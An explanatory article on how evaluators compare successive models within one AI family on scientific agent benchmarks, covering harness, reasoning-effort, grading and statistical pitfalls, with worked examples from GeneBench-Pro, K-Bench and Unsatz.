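# Capability ladders within model families: how agent performance on scientific tasks changes with model generation

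## What is a capability ladder, and what is being measured?

A capability ladder is the set of scores that successive AI models in one family earn on the same tasks. A model family is everything a vendor releases under one name, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Evaluators build ladders to find out what changes when a vendor replaces one model with the next. Each rung is one model, tested under a stated configuration. The smallest ladder has two rungs, and vendors often publish one when they launch a model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

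Scientific evaluations increasingly test agents, which are models that can open files, run programs, look at the results and choose a next step. The first science tests were exams, and models quickly came close to full marks on some of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 on GPQA, a set of questions written by PhD-level experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) divides the tests since 2020 into three overlapping generations, which measure knowledge, then written procedure such as laboratory protocols, then work that an agent has carried out.

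### Why the vendor stays fixed, and what varies anyway

The reasons for staying with one vendor are mostly practical. A researcher can reach every model the vendor still serves through one account and one programming interface. Moving a test to the next rung can start with changing the model's name in the request, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to do. The order of releases is also on record. The site endoflife.date, which tracks software support, gives a release day for every GPT model back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing models from different vendors introduces differences in tool format and safeguards that are unrelated to the passage of time.

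OpenAI shut down GPT-4 on 23 October 2026 and is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. Once a model is shut down, nobody can run new tests on it through OpenAI's interface, so a ladder on new tasks has to start with a later model.

Very little inside the model stays fixed between releases, and the training data changes every time. Anthropic gave November 2024 as the end of the training data for Claude Sonnet 3.7, March 2025 for Sonnet 4 and July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5. This matters a good deal for scientific tasks, because a paper published in spring 2025 could be in Sonnet 4.5's training data but not in Sonnet 3.7's. The dates also differ among models offered at the same time. In September 2026, the knowledge cutoffs of Anthropic's current models ran from February 2025 for Haiku 4.5 to June 2026 for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

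Training methods change too. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research. Architecture and size may also change, but outsiders usually cannot check. OpenAI's *Models* lists price, context window, output limit and knowledge cutoff, but not architecture or parameter count. The difference in performance between two rungs therefore reflects everything the vendor changed between them, and a ladder alone cannot show which change caused it.

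### Generation and tier

A generation is a model's place in the order of releases within its family. A tier is a size or price class within a generation. At the start of December 2026 the Claude and GPT ranges looked like this, with prices in dollars per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for input and output:

| Place in the range | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fable 5.2 ($8 / $40) | GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) |
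| Second | Opus 5.5 ($4 / $20) | GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 / $10) |
| Third | Sonnet 5.5 ($2 / $10) | GPT-6.1 Terra ($1 / $5) |
| Fourth | Haiku 5.5 (from $0.10 / $0.50) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 / $0.50) |

The Claude column follows Anthropic's *Models overview*. The GPT column contains three different version numbers because OpenAI updates its tiers on separate schedules. Comparing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.2 Astra therefore changes both generation and tier, and the two models differ eightyfold in price. An evaluator has to compare models within one tier to see the effect of generation.

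Building a capability ladder from product names is difficult because a name can move between tiers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship. A month later, GPT-6 Astra became the flagship, and Sol became the name of the cheaper model beneath it. A ladder of every model called Sol would start with a flagship and continue with second-tier models at half the price. A product can also become a setting. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 pro, which is being retired, with GPT-6.1 Sol in "pro" mode.

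Version numbers are also an unreliable way to order models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) put it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November. Sorting these models by number would place Fable 5.2 before Opus 5.5, even though Fable 5.2 is the later release and sits in the higher tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names in its title refer to the same model, launched with different safeguards for different users.

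Google's latest model names are even less informative. They drop the tier word used in earlier names such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). Both are called "Gemini 4", and nobody could tell from the names which came first. The safe course is to order rungs by release date and to define each model's tier by its place in the range on that date.

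### One task from prompt to grade

K-Bench is a good example of an agent test because its tasks are real requests. Brueckner and colleagues work at K-Dense, a company that hosts a scientific agent online. They took the first message and any attached files from each of 178 user sessions and ran each request with nine models, for a total of 1,602 runs.

One type of request they describe includes a table of counts from an RNA-seq experiment, which measures how active each gene is in each sample. The scientist wants to know which genes differ in activity between groups of samples, and whether there is a real batch effect, meaning a difference caused by processing samples on separate occasions.

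The run begins when the harness sends the model this message and the file. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and limits. K-Bench used an off-the-shelf harness called pi inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the agent can do no damage. Its tools let a model run shell commands, read and edit files, search the web and check sources.

The model cannot open the file directly, so it writes a tool call, such as a command to print the first rows of the table. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model may then write a script to compare the groups. If the script crashes because two sample labels don't match, the harness returns the error message in the same way, and the model can fix the script. A run may repeat this loop many times.

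Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts or answers, applies on every turn. GPT-6 Astra offers five levels, from low to max. Google calls its version "thinking levels", and Gemini 4 Neon has four (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*). Brueckner and colleagues requested the maximum wherever a model offered one. The setting can greatly change what a task costs. The programmer Simon Willison gives new models the same small task, drawing a pelican on a bicycle. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max.

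The model's thinking and every file and error message it reads count against the token budget, which caps the text a model may read and write during one task. An agent that reaches the cap has to stop with whatever it has finished, so a small budget can turn a slow but correct analysis into a failure. A plot of score against the compute allowed is called a capability curve. Some tests limit time instead. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an agent that ARIA, a British research funding agency, built to discover the hidden laws of five simulated worlds. Albert's tools are three to six instruments per world, and its actions are experiments. It proposes hypotheses, picks one, tests it and begins again, for up to 24 hours. When its records grow too long for the model to read at once, part of the harness summarizes them, so the information the model has in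 later experiments depends partly on that software.

The run ends with a submission. For the RNA-seq request, a good submission might be a table of genes, a plot and a written account of the batch effect. K-Bench users had no reference answers, so Brueckner and colleagues used three language models as judges. The judges read the record of the run, opened any files it produced and scored the work on eight dimensions. A score of 8 out of 10 means a specialist would accept the work with minor edits. In 47.9% of runs, there was no file to open. Other tests, such as GeneBench-Pro, have an exact answer key. GeneBench-Pro's designers know the true answer because they simulate the genomic data.

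Where the grader gives a plain pass or fail, the usual summary is the pass rate, which is the share of attempts marked correct, averaged over tasks. With T tasks, n attempts at each and cᵢ passes on task i, it equals (1/T) × Σ(cᵢ/n). Averaging matters because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Rowstron and Chadha instead run each model three times in each world and keep the run that found the most rules, which produces higher numbers. On a pass-or-fail task, a model with a 30% pass rate would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time.

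### A question with one reply

OpenAI's FrontierScience, from December 2025, is an example of the older, much simpler kind of test. The model answers a question in physics, chemistry or biology. A grading model either compares the answer with a short key or scores it against a ten-point rubric, where a score of at least seven points counts as correct. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research questions.

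When a model answers a question in a single reply, there are no intermediate steps for a harness to help or disrupt. An agent, unlike such a model, can recover from a mistake after a script fails. But it can also fail in new ways, such as identifying the right method but never saving the result, or using up its budget on an unproductive approach.

Even here, OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at xhigh reasoning effort and the other reasoning models at high. In its own tests, longer thinking raised the accuracy of both GPT-5.2 and o3. GPT-5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76% on the olympiad questions, is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.2 was the better model.

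### A score belongs to a configuration

The central difficulty with every ladder is that a published score depends on the model, the harness, the reasoning effort, the token budget, the grader and the particular set of tasks. As Rowstron and Chadha write, "scientific agents are systems". The difference between two rungs reflects a difference between the models only to the extent that everything else stayed the same.

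Leaving the settings alone may not keep the rest of a comparison the same, because defaults can change between model generations. Claude Opus 5 ran at high effort by default, while Opus 5.5 runs at medium. An evaluator who accepts both defaults changes the effort along with the model, and probably understates the newer model's performance.

Choosing the same label for both models is better, though the label doesn't stand for a fixed amount of thinking. Willison's drawings also include some by GPT-6 Astra, which cost 18.37 cents at high effort and 63.21 cents at max. Because the prompt is tiny, nearly all of the cost is output, so dividing it by each model's output price gives a rough token count. At high effort the newer model used about 2,900 tokens and the older one about 3,700. At max the newer model used far more, about 22,000 tokens against 12,600. Each figure comes from a single drawing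 and would shift on a second try, but the differences are enough to raise doubt that "max" stands for the same amount of thinking in both models.

A fixed harness may also suit one model better than the next. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user for clarification, and it supplies instructions to keep the model working. In a benchmark run, usually nobody is there to answer, so a harness whose instructions worked well for GPT-5.6 Sol could record a failure for Astra on a task Astra can do.

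The choice of harness can determine whether a newer model appears better or worse than earlier ones. *AstaBench* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, tested agents on more than 2,400 research problems. GPT-5 scored about 3% above o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in ReAct, a simple harness that alternates reasoning with tool calls, but did worse than earlier models in three of Ai2's specialised science agents. Ai2 speculated that OpenAI might have trained GPT-5 for ReAct-style work.

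Safeguards and graders are also part of the configuration. Brueckner and colleagues started with 200 sessions and kept the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models, because several models decline some requests on safety grounds. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the published results for Claude Fable 5.2 exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

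## How do evaluators build a ladder, and when is a difference between two models real?

Evaluators build a ladder either by rerunning the old models alongside the new one, with the same tasks, harness, settings and grader, or by joining published scores. Rerunning costs more and works only while the vendor still serves the old models. Joining published scores reaches further back, but it counts the effect of any change between the tests as progress.

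### Rerun ladders and joined ladders

A clean example of a rerun ladder comes from business rather than science. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 615 questions, from 238 business-school cases, to four OpenAI models released over about two years. Each model answered in a single reply, so there was no harness to vary. A grading model checked each answer against a list of points from the instructor's solution and gave partial credit. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4.

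Joining scores from different versions of a test can distort comparisons between models, as the evaluation group METR found when it revised its own test. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's move from 170 tasks to 228 and to different testing software. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old estimates and 59 times as long on the new ones. Comparing the old GPT-4 estimate with the new GPT-5 estimate would give a ratio of 25. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

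METR reran only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. METR's longest trend line therefore still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it is itself partly a joined ladder.

Models on a ladder joined from separate sources may not even have been tested on the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs, but according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI also reports that switching the harness on this test changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On another agent test, the Chinese company Minimax reported a gap of 23 percentage points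 between its own programming interface and the standard one. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It reran the key models and dropped the older results from its default graph, which is the right way to treat a break in a series.

Combining scores from different sources is safer when the model answers each question in a single reply. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores were close to its own reruns. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings.

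An evaluator who can't rerun every model can test a few under both protocols to see how much the change affects scores. METR tested five models this way on its old tasks, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old software.

### Which models, and which tasks

Access often decides which model family an evaluator can study. Patel and colleagues chose OpenAI's because they could still reliably access all four models, but OpenAI says GPT-4.1 will follow GPT-5 into retirement on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody can repeat the middle of this ladder through the standard interface, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a week before that date Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 would follow. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired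 models, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retirement. But preserved weights don't help outside evaluators unless Anthropic serves the model again. Evaluators can at least keep the old models' answers and files, so that a new grader can mark old and new work together.

To distinguish between models, a benchmark needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for all of them. In K-Bench, the test of real requests to a scientific agent, most judges were fully satisfied with all nine models on 6 of the 178 tasks and with none of the models on 22. If a model passes a task when most judges are fully satisfied, those 28 tasks can't separate any two of the models.

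Patel and colleagues attribute the small last step of their ladder, 2.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to scores nearing the ceiling. Their stricter measure, which counts only answers that cover every point on the list, makes this explanation less convincing. GPT-5.4 reached only 47.6% on that measure, far from 100%, yet it gained just 1.1 points over GPT-5. The strict measure may still have a ceiling well below 100%, since they concede that it can be unreasonable to expect an open-ended answer to cover every point.

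Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR (2026) groups its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. A model that is good at one task in a family is probably good at the others, and an analysis that ignores this will make the result look more certain than it is.

### Which harness, and which settings

K-Bench uses the protocol that a rerun ladder needs, although it is not a ladder itself because its only two models from one family, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, are tiers of the same generation. Brueckner and colleagues ran all nine models in the same stock harness, wrote no prompts for particular models, added no scientific skills or helper agents, and did not retry failed runs. Their reason is that changing the harness can move results about as much as changing the model. If both change at once, nobody can tell which caused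 the difference.

This choice makes K-Bench less realistic. The scientists who sent the original requests were using K-Dense's own product, which has access to more than 200 databases and comes with scientific skills. The stock harness had neither, so K-Bench scores may well understate what a scientist would get from the same model inside the product. But an evaluator who tunes a harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best systems can do.

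Besides fixing the reasoning effort, Brueckner and colleagues recorded each model's exact identifier, provider and context window. Settings are also worth checking, because they can fail to take effect. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss through the reseller OpenRouter, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning effort correctly, and the model scored the same at all three effort levels.

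### How many repeats

K-Bench ran each model once on each task, for a total of 1,602 runs. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't separate a model's ability from the luck of a single run.

Identical runs of the same agent can produce substantially different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how the hardware batches and rounds its calculations can still change a token. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text,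 and the agent then followed a different strategy to the end.

A few repeated runs may not be enough when the gap is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents by the average of three runs each. The weaker pairing of agent and model came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible three-run draws. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each agent.

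### Variation between tasks and between runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between runs on the same task

The variance between tasks arises because another equally good set of tasks would have been a little easier or harder. Adding tasks reduces both this variance and the variance between repeated runs of the same task, while adding repeats reduces only the latter.

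Most evaluators estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. To bootstrap over tasks, a program draws 178 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 178 in the test, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on the drawn tasks and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. K-Bench's leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 8.04 out of 10, with an interval from 7.80 to 8.23 that reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

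To account for variation between runs, the program has to resample runs as well as tasks. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on agent skills, describes how to do this for two methods with three runs each. The program draws three runs with replacement, draws tasks within each of those runs, scores both methods on the same draws, and records the difference. It repeats this 10,000 times. With only three runs to draw from, the estimate of run-to-run variation is bound to be rough. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, measures the two sources of variation separately. It uses a bootstrap over tasks and reports the spread over three runs, which was 0.81 points for GPT-5.4.

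Scoring both models on the same draws is an example of pairing, which can make a test much more sensitive. A hard task tends to be hard for both models, so its difficulty largely cancels when the evaluator looks at the difference on each task. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half. If each model is tested once and only the averages are compared, they must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing by problem or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

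### A worked example with 80 tasks

In the Unsatz benchmark, an agent must work out the hidden equations of a simulated system, called a world. It runs experiments within a limited budget and writes its model of the world as a short program. The program passes if it predicts experiments the agent never saw, including interventions and much longer runs, with an error below a tenth of the system's variation. Worlds with random behaviour have a separate pass rule. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine models once on each of 80 worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. These two models come from different vendors, so they don't form a ladder and only illustrate the test.

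| | Fable 5.1 solved it | Fable 5.1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra solved it** | 36 | 12 |
| **GPT-6 Astra failed** | 2 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the worlds on which the two models had different outcomes. There are 14 of these, and GPT-6 Astra won 12. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 would be a fair coin toss. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely sequences of wins, 91 give GPT-6 Astra exactly 12, 14 give it 13, and one gives it all 14. The chance of 12 or more is therefore 106/16,384, or about 0.0065. Fable 5.1 could equally have won 12 or more, so the test doubles this to p = 0.013.

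The same results are much weaker evidence of a difference if the analysis ignores the pairing. Comparing 48 out of 80 with 38 out of 80 as if each model had been tested on a separate set of 80 worlds gives a p-value of about 0.11.

When Ji and colleagues ran these two models again on 20 of the worlds, the new outcome differed from the first in 18 of 80 cases, or about 22%. The two models' outcomes differed from each other on 14 worlds, or 17.5%, which is about as often as outcomes differed between runs of the same model. The evidence that one model is better is therefore the 12 to 2 split among those 14 worlds. GPT-6 Astra also solved more of the 20 worlds in each of the three rounds.

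### Why three points are too few

On 80 tasks, each task is worth 1.25 points. A newer model that beats its predecessor by about three points has a net lead of two or three tasks. Here are some ways the disagreements could fall, with the exact McNemar p-value for each:

| Only the newer model solved | Only the older model solved | Gain in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
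| 6 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 3 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 2 | 12.5 | 0.01 |

Even if the newer model solved three extra tasks and lost none, the p-value would be 0.25. The smallest lead that can reach the 5% level is six tasks to none, or 7.5 points, and in practice a newer model usually loses a few tasks that its predecessor solved. If 14 tasks were solved by only one of the two models, the newer model would need to have solved at least 12 of them. Ji and colleagues put the standard error of a difference between two agents at 4.6 points, so a gap must be about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level.

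If two adjacent models disagreed on 17.5% of tasks, as this pair did, an evaluator would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gain. Ji and colleagues calculate that running each of the 80 tasks three times would lower the standard error only to between 2.7 and 3.5 points, so a gap would still have to exceed 5 points to be detectable. For the same number of runs, new tasks gave at least as much precision as repeats. Repeats make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write, for example because each one needs an expert.

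Even with 615 questions, the business study's last step, a 2.3-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, is close to the margin of error. GPT-5.4's interval ran from 85.8% to 88.7%. If GPT-5's was about as wide, an unpaired comparison has a margin of roughly 2 points either way, and somewhat more after accounting for several questions coming from the same case. A paired comparison would probably have a smaller margin. The full gain of 23.3 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 is far larger than any of these margins.

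A narrow interval does not rule out grader bias, and adding tasks narrows the interval without removing the bias. In K-Bench's paired comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.64. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges, and no other judge ranked it first.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

An evaluator who compares many pairs of models will find some large gaps by luck, and nine models make 36 pairs. Holm's correction, a common remedy, sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If all 36 Unsatz pairs were equally interesting, the correction would multiply the 0.013 by at least 22, making the result no longer significant. If the evaluator had planned to compare only those two models, the 0.013 would need no correction.

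To pre-register a comparison, the evaluator writes down the tasks, the pairs of models to compare, the number of runs and the statistical test before the runs begin. SciResearch-Eval did this for its study of laboratory measurement. The plan should also state the smallest difference that would change a decision, because that determines how many tasks and runs the study needs.

Held-out tasks guard against a different error, in which a newer model scores higher only because its later training data contained the solutions. Ji and colleagues generated Unsatz's worlds from private random seeds fixed before any agent ran. Brueckner and colleagues keep K-Bench's tasks private because they are users' own requests, so nobody outside K-Dense can add the next model to the comparison. Unsatz partly avoids this problem because Ji and colleagues plan to release its generator along with the seeds of the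 80 worlds. Those worlds will then be public, but an evaluator can generate new ones and run every model still available on them.

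## How much did each GPT generation gain on genomic analysis?

On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of genomic analysis, GPT-5.2 had a pass rate of 4.9%. GPT-5.4 raised it to 8.9% and GPT-5.5 to 12.0%, and then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 28.7%. Each figure is for the model's best reasoning effort. Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, ran these models on the same 129 problems in the same harness, which makes this a rerun ladder. They also repeated the test at every effort level from none upwards, which shows how much each gain depends on the effort setting.

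The problems cover genetics and related fields such as drug response, cancer and protein measurement. In each, the agent must estimate a quantity that would inform a decision, such as whether a genetic signal is strong enough to justify work on a drug. The outside experts who reviewed problems estimated that a typical one would take a specialist 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026).

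### Why Li and Ho simulated the data

Scientists who analyse real data often have several defensible ways to proceed. Li and Ho argue that this spoils many long tests that use real datasets, because at any step an agent may make a reasonable choice that the designer never considered. If each of six steps had a 10% chance of this happening, an agent that made no mistakes would still fail 47% of the time.

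They therefore simulate the data and plant the complications themselves. The right answer is the estimate a correct analysis produces from the files. It can differ from the value set in the simulator, because chance variation may make that value impossible to recover. Li and Ho then run plausible but wrong analyses to check that each misses the answer by a clear margin. They also check that small, reasonable changes to the correct analysis, such as a slightly different quality cutoff, lead to the same grade.

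A decision point is a step in the analysis where a plausible but wrong choice leads to a substantially different answer. Each problem has between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6.

The agent works in a Linux container with Python, R and standard genomics tools, but no internet access. In the prompt, Li and Ho tell the agent what to estimate but not how. They also tell it, falsely, that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of its reasoning counts towards the grade. A Python script checks only the final answer. A run passes only if every graded item is right, within a set tolerance for numbers, so a run with one late mistake scores the same as one that went wrong at the start.

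Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems and found errors, some of them serious. In one problem, the reference solution did not properly implement LD score regression, the established method the problem was about, so an agent that used the method correctly could have failed. Li and Ho fixed this problem and withdrew two others, leaving 82. The other 47 problems in the test had no outside review. At max effort, Sol passed 25.7% of the reviewed problems and 34.1% of the rest, so there is no sign that faulty answer keys lower scores on the unreviewed problems. This is only a rough check, because Li and Ho did not choose the problems for review at random.

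### How one wrong choice ruins a carrier-screening answer

One problem is about screening for a recessive disease caused by a gene that Li and Ho call DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents are carriers, in which case the chance is one in four. The agent has to estimate the risk for a couple in which one person, of African ancestry, tested negative and the other comes from a list of potential partners. It receives five tables: the screened adults, the potential partners, control samples, descriptions of what the assay looks for, and the raw measurements.

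The agent first has to work out who is a carrier. One reportable variant is a partial deletion of the gene, but duplicated DNA can produce a similar signal. Some people also have several marker rows from the same copy of the chromosome, which should count as one variant. An agent that treats every positive row as a carrier will get the carrier frequency wrong.

Next, it has to estimate how many carriers the test misses. The control samples show that the assay is relatively poor at detecting the deletion in people of African ancestry. If *f* is the share of people who are carriers and *s* is the share of carriers the test detects, then, ignoring false positives, the chance that someone with a negative result is a carrier is

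*f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)]

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of a group are carriers. If the test detects 90% of carriers, someone who tests negative still has a 1.1% chance of being one. If it detects only 60%, the chance is 4.3%. An agent that pools the controls from all ancestries could apply the 90% rate to a group whose actual rate is 60%, and so report about a quarter of the true risk.

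In the last step, the agent estimates how common carriers are among potential partners. Only some partners have assay data, and they are not representative of the full list, so the agent has to adjust for the difference. If it just averages the tested partners, its estimate will describe them rather than all potential partners.

The couple's risk is the first person's remaining carrier risk multiplied by the partner's chance of being a carrier and by one quarter. The correct values are 0.0396 for the remaining carrier risk and 0.00277 for the couple's risk, which implies that about 28% of potential partners are carriers. An error in the first person's risk also makes the couple's risk wrong, so an agent that pooled the controls would fail even if it handled the partners perfectly.

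### The ladder

Li and Ho ran each standard GPT model ten times on each problem, and its Pro version, which uses more computing per answer, five times. The table shows the standard models' results at their best effort setting. A problem counts as "never solved" if every attempt failed.

| Model | Effort | Pass rate (95% interval) | Problems never solved | Problems solved at least half the time | Pro pass rate |
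|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 4.9% (2.7–7.4) | 77.5% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | xhigh | 8.9% (6.0–12.1) | 67.4% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 12.0% (8.2–16.1) | 64.3% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | max | 16.5% (11.6–21.7) | 64.3% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 23.3% (17.8–29.2) | 49.6% | 21.7% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 28.7% (22.5–35.1) | 45.7% | 30.2% | 31.5% |

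The six pass rates cover four GPT generations, because Luna, Terra and Sol are all tiers of GPT-5.6. With Sol, the flagship, representing GPT-5.6, the gains between successive generations are 4.0, 3.1 and 16.7 percentage points, so most of the progress came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Tier also matters a great deal. Sol scored 12.2 points higher than Luna, a larger gap than the 7.1 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

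The two smaller gains are also much less certain. Li and Ho give an interval for each score but not for the differences. If the scores were independent, their intervals would imply margins of about ±4 points for the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, ±5 for the gain to GPT-5.5 and ±7 for the gain to Sol. Only the last gain is clearly larger than its margin. A paired analysis would probably narrow these margins and might well confirm the smaller gains too.

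All-or-nothing grading may explain part of the size of the last gain. If every problem had six independent decision points and a model had the same chance of getting each one right, a 12.0% pass rate would correspond to about 70% accuracy at each decision point, and a 28.7% pass rate to about 81%. The real problems vary too much for these figures to be estimates, but they illustrate how a moderate improvement at each decision point can more than double the pass rate.

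GPT-5.2 solved 2 of the 129 problems at least half the time, GPT-5.5 solved 11, and Sol solved 39. Sol still failed every attempt on 59 problems, compared with 83 for GPT-5.5.

The gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol was smaller between the Pro versions, at 11.0 points, because Pro added 8.5 points to GPT-5.5 but only 2.8 to Sol. The shares of never-solved problems are not comparable between Pro and standard runs, because the Pro models had half as many attempts. Sol Pro never solved 55.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% for standard Sol, despite its higher pass rate. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has a 59% chance of failing all of five attempts, but only a 35% chance of failing all of ten.

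### What reasoning effort and tokens contribute

Sol's score depends heavily on how much it reasons:

| Sol's effort | Pass rate | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7% | 1,400 |
| low | 14.4% | 5,600 |
| medium | 22.5% | 14,400 |
| high | 24.4% | 19,500 |
| xhigh | 26.8% | 25,700 |
| max | 28.7% | 33,200 |

Sol's scores span 25.0 points across reasoning settings, slightly more than the 23.8 points between GPT-5.2 and Sol at their best settings. Sol makes three quarters of that gain by medium effort. Going from medium to max adds the remaining 6.2 points and more than doubles the tokens used.

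Sol scored 3.7% without reasoning, and GPT-5.2 scored 4.9% at xhigh. The intervals overlap so much that the two scores are best treated as a tie, but Sol used 1,400 tokens and GPT-5.2 used 52,000. Every other GPT model tested scored between 0.5% and 1.0% without reasoning, so that setting shows almost no progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

Only the GPT-5.6 models have results at max, which complicates comparing models at their best effort settings. At xhigh, Sol scored 26.8%, still more than twice GPT-5.5's score at the same setting. But Luna scored 10.8% at xhigh, slightly below GPT-5.5, and moved ahead only at max, where it used 118,200 tokens per attempt, about four times as many as GPT-5.5 used at xhigh.

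Li and Ho also plot pass rate against the average number of tokens used, which makes it possible to compare models that wrote about the same amount. These are the results closest to 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Effort | Average tokens used | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 18,100 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 18,600 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 19,800 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium | 15,600 | 4.7% |
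| GPT-5.6 Terra | high | 22,200 | 16.2% |
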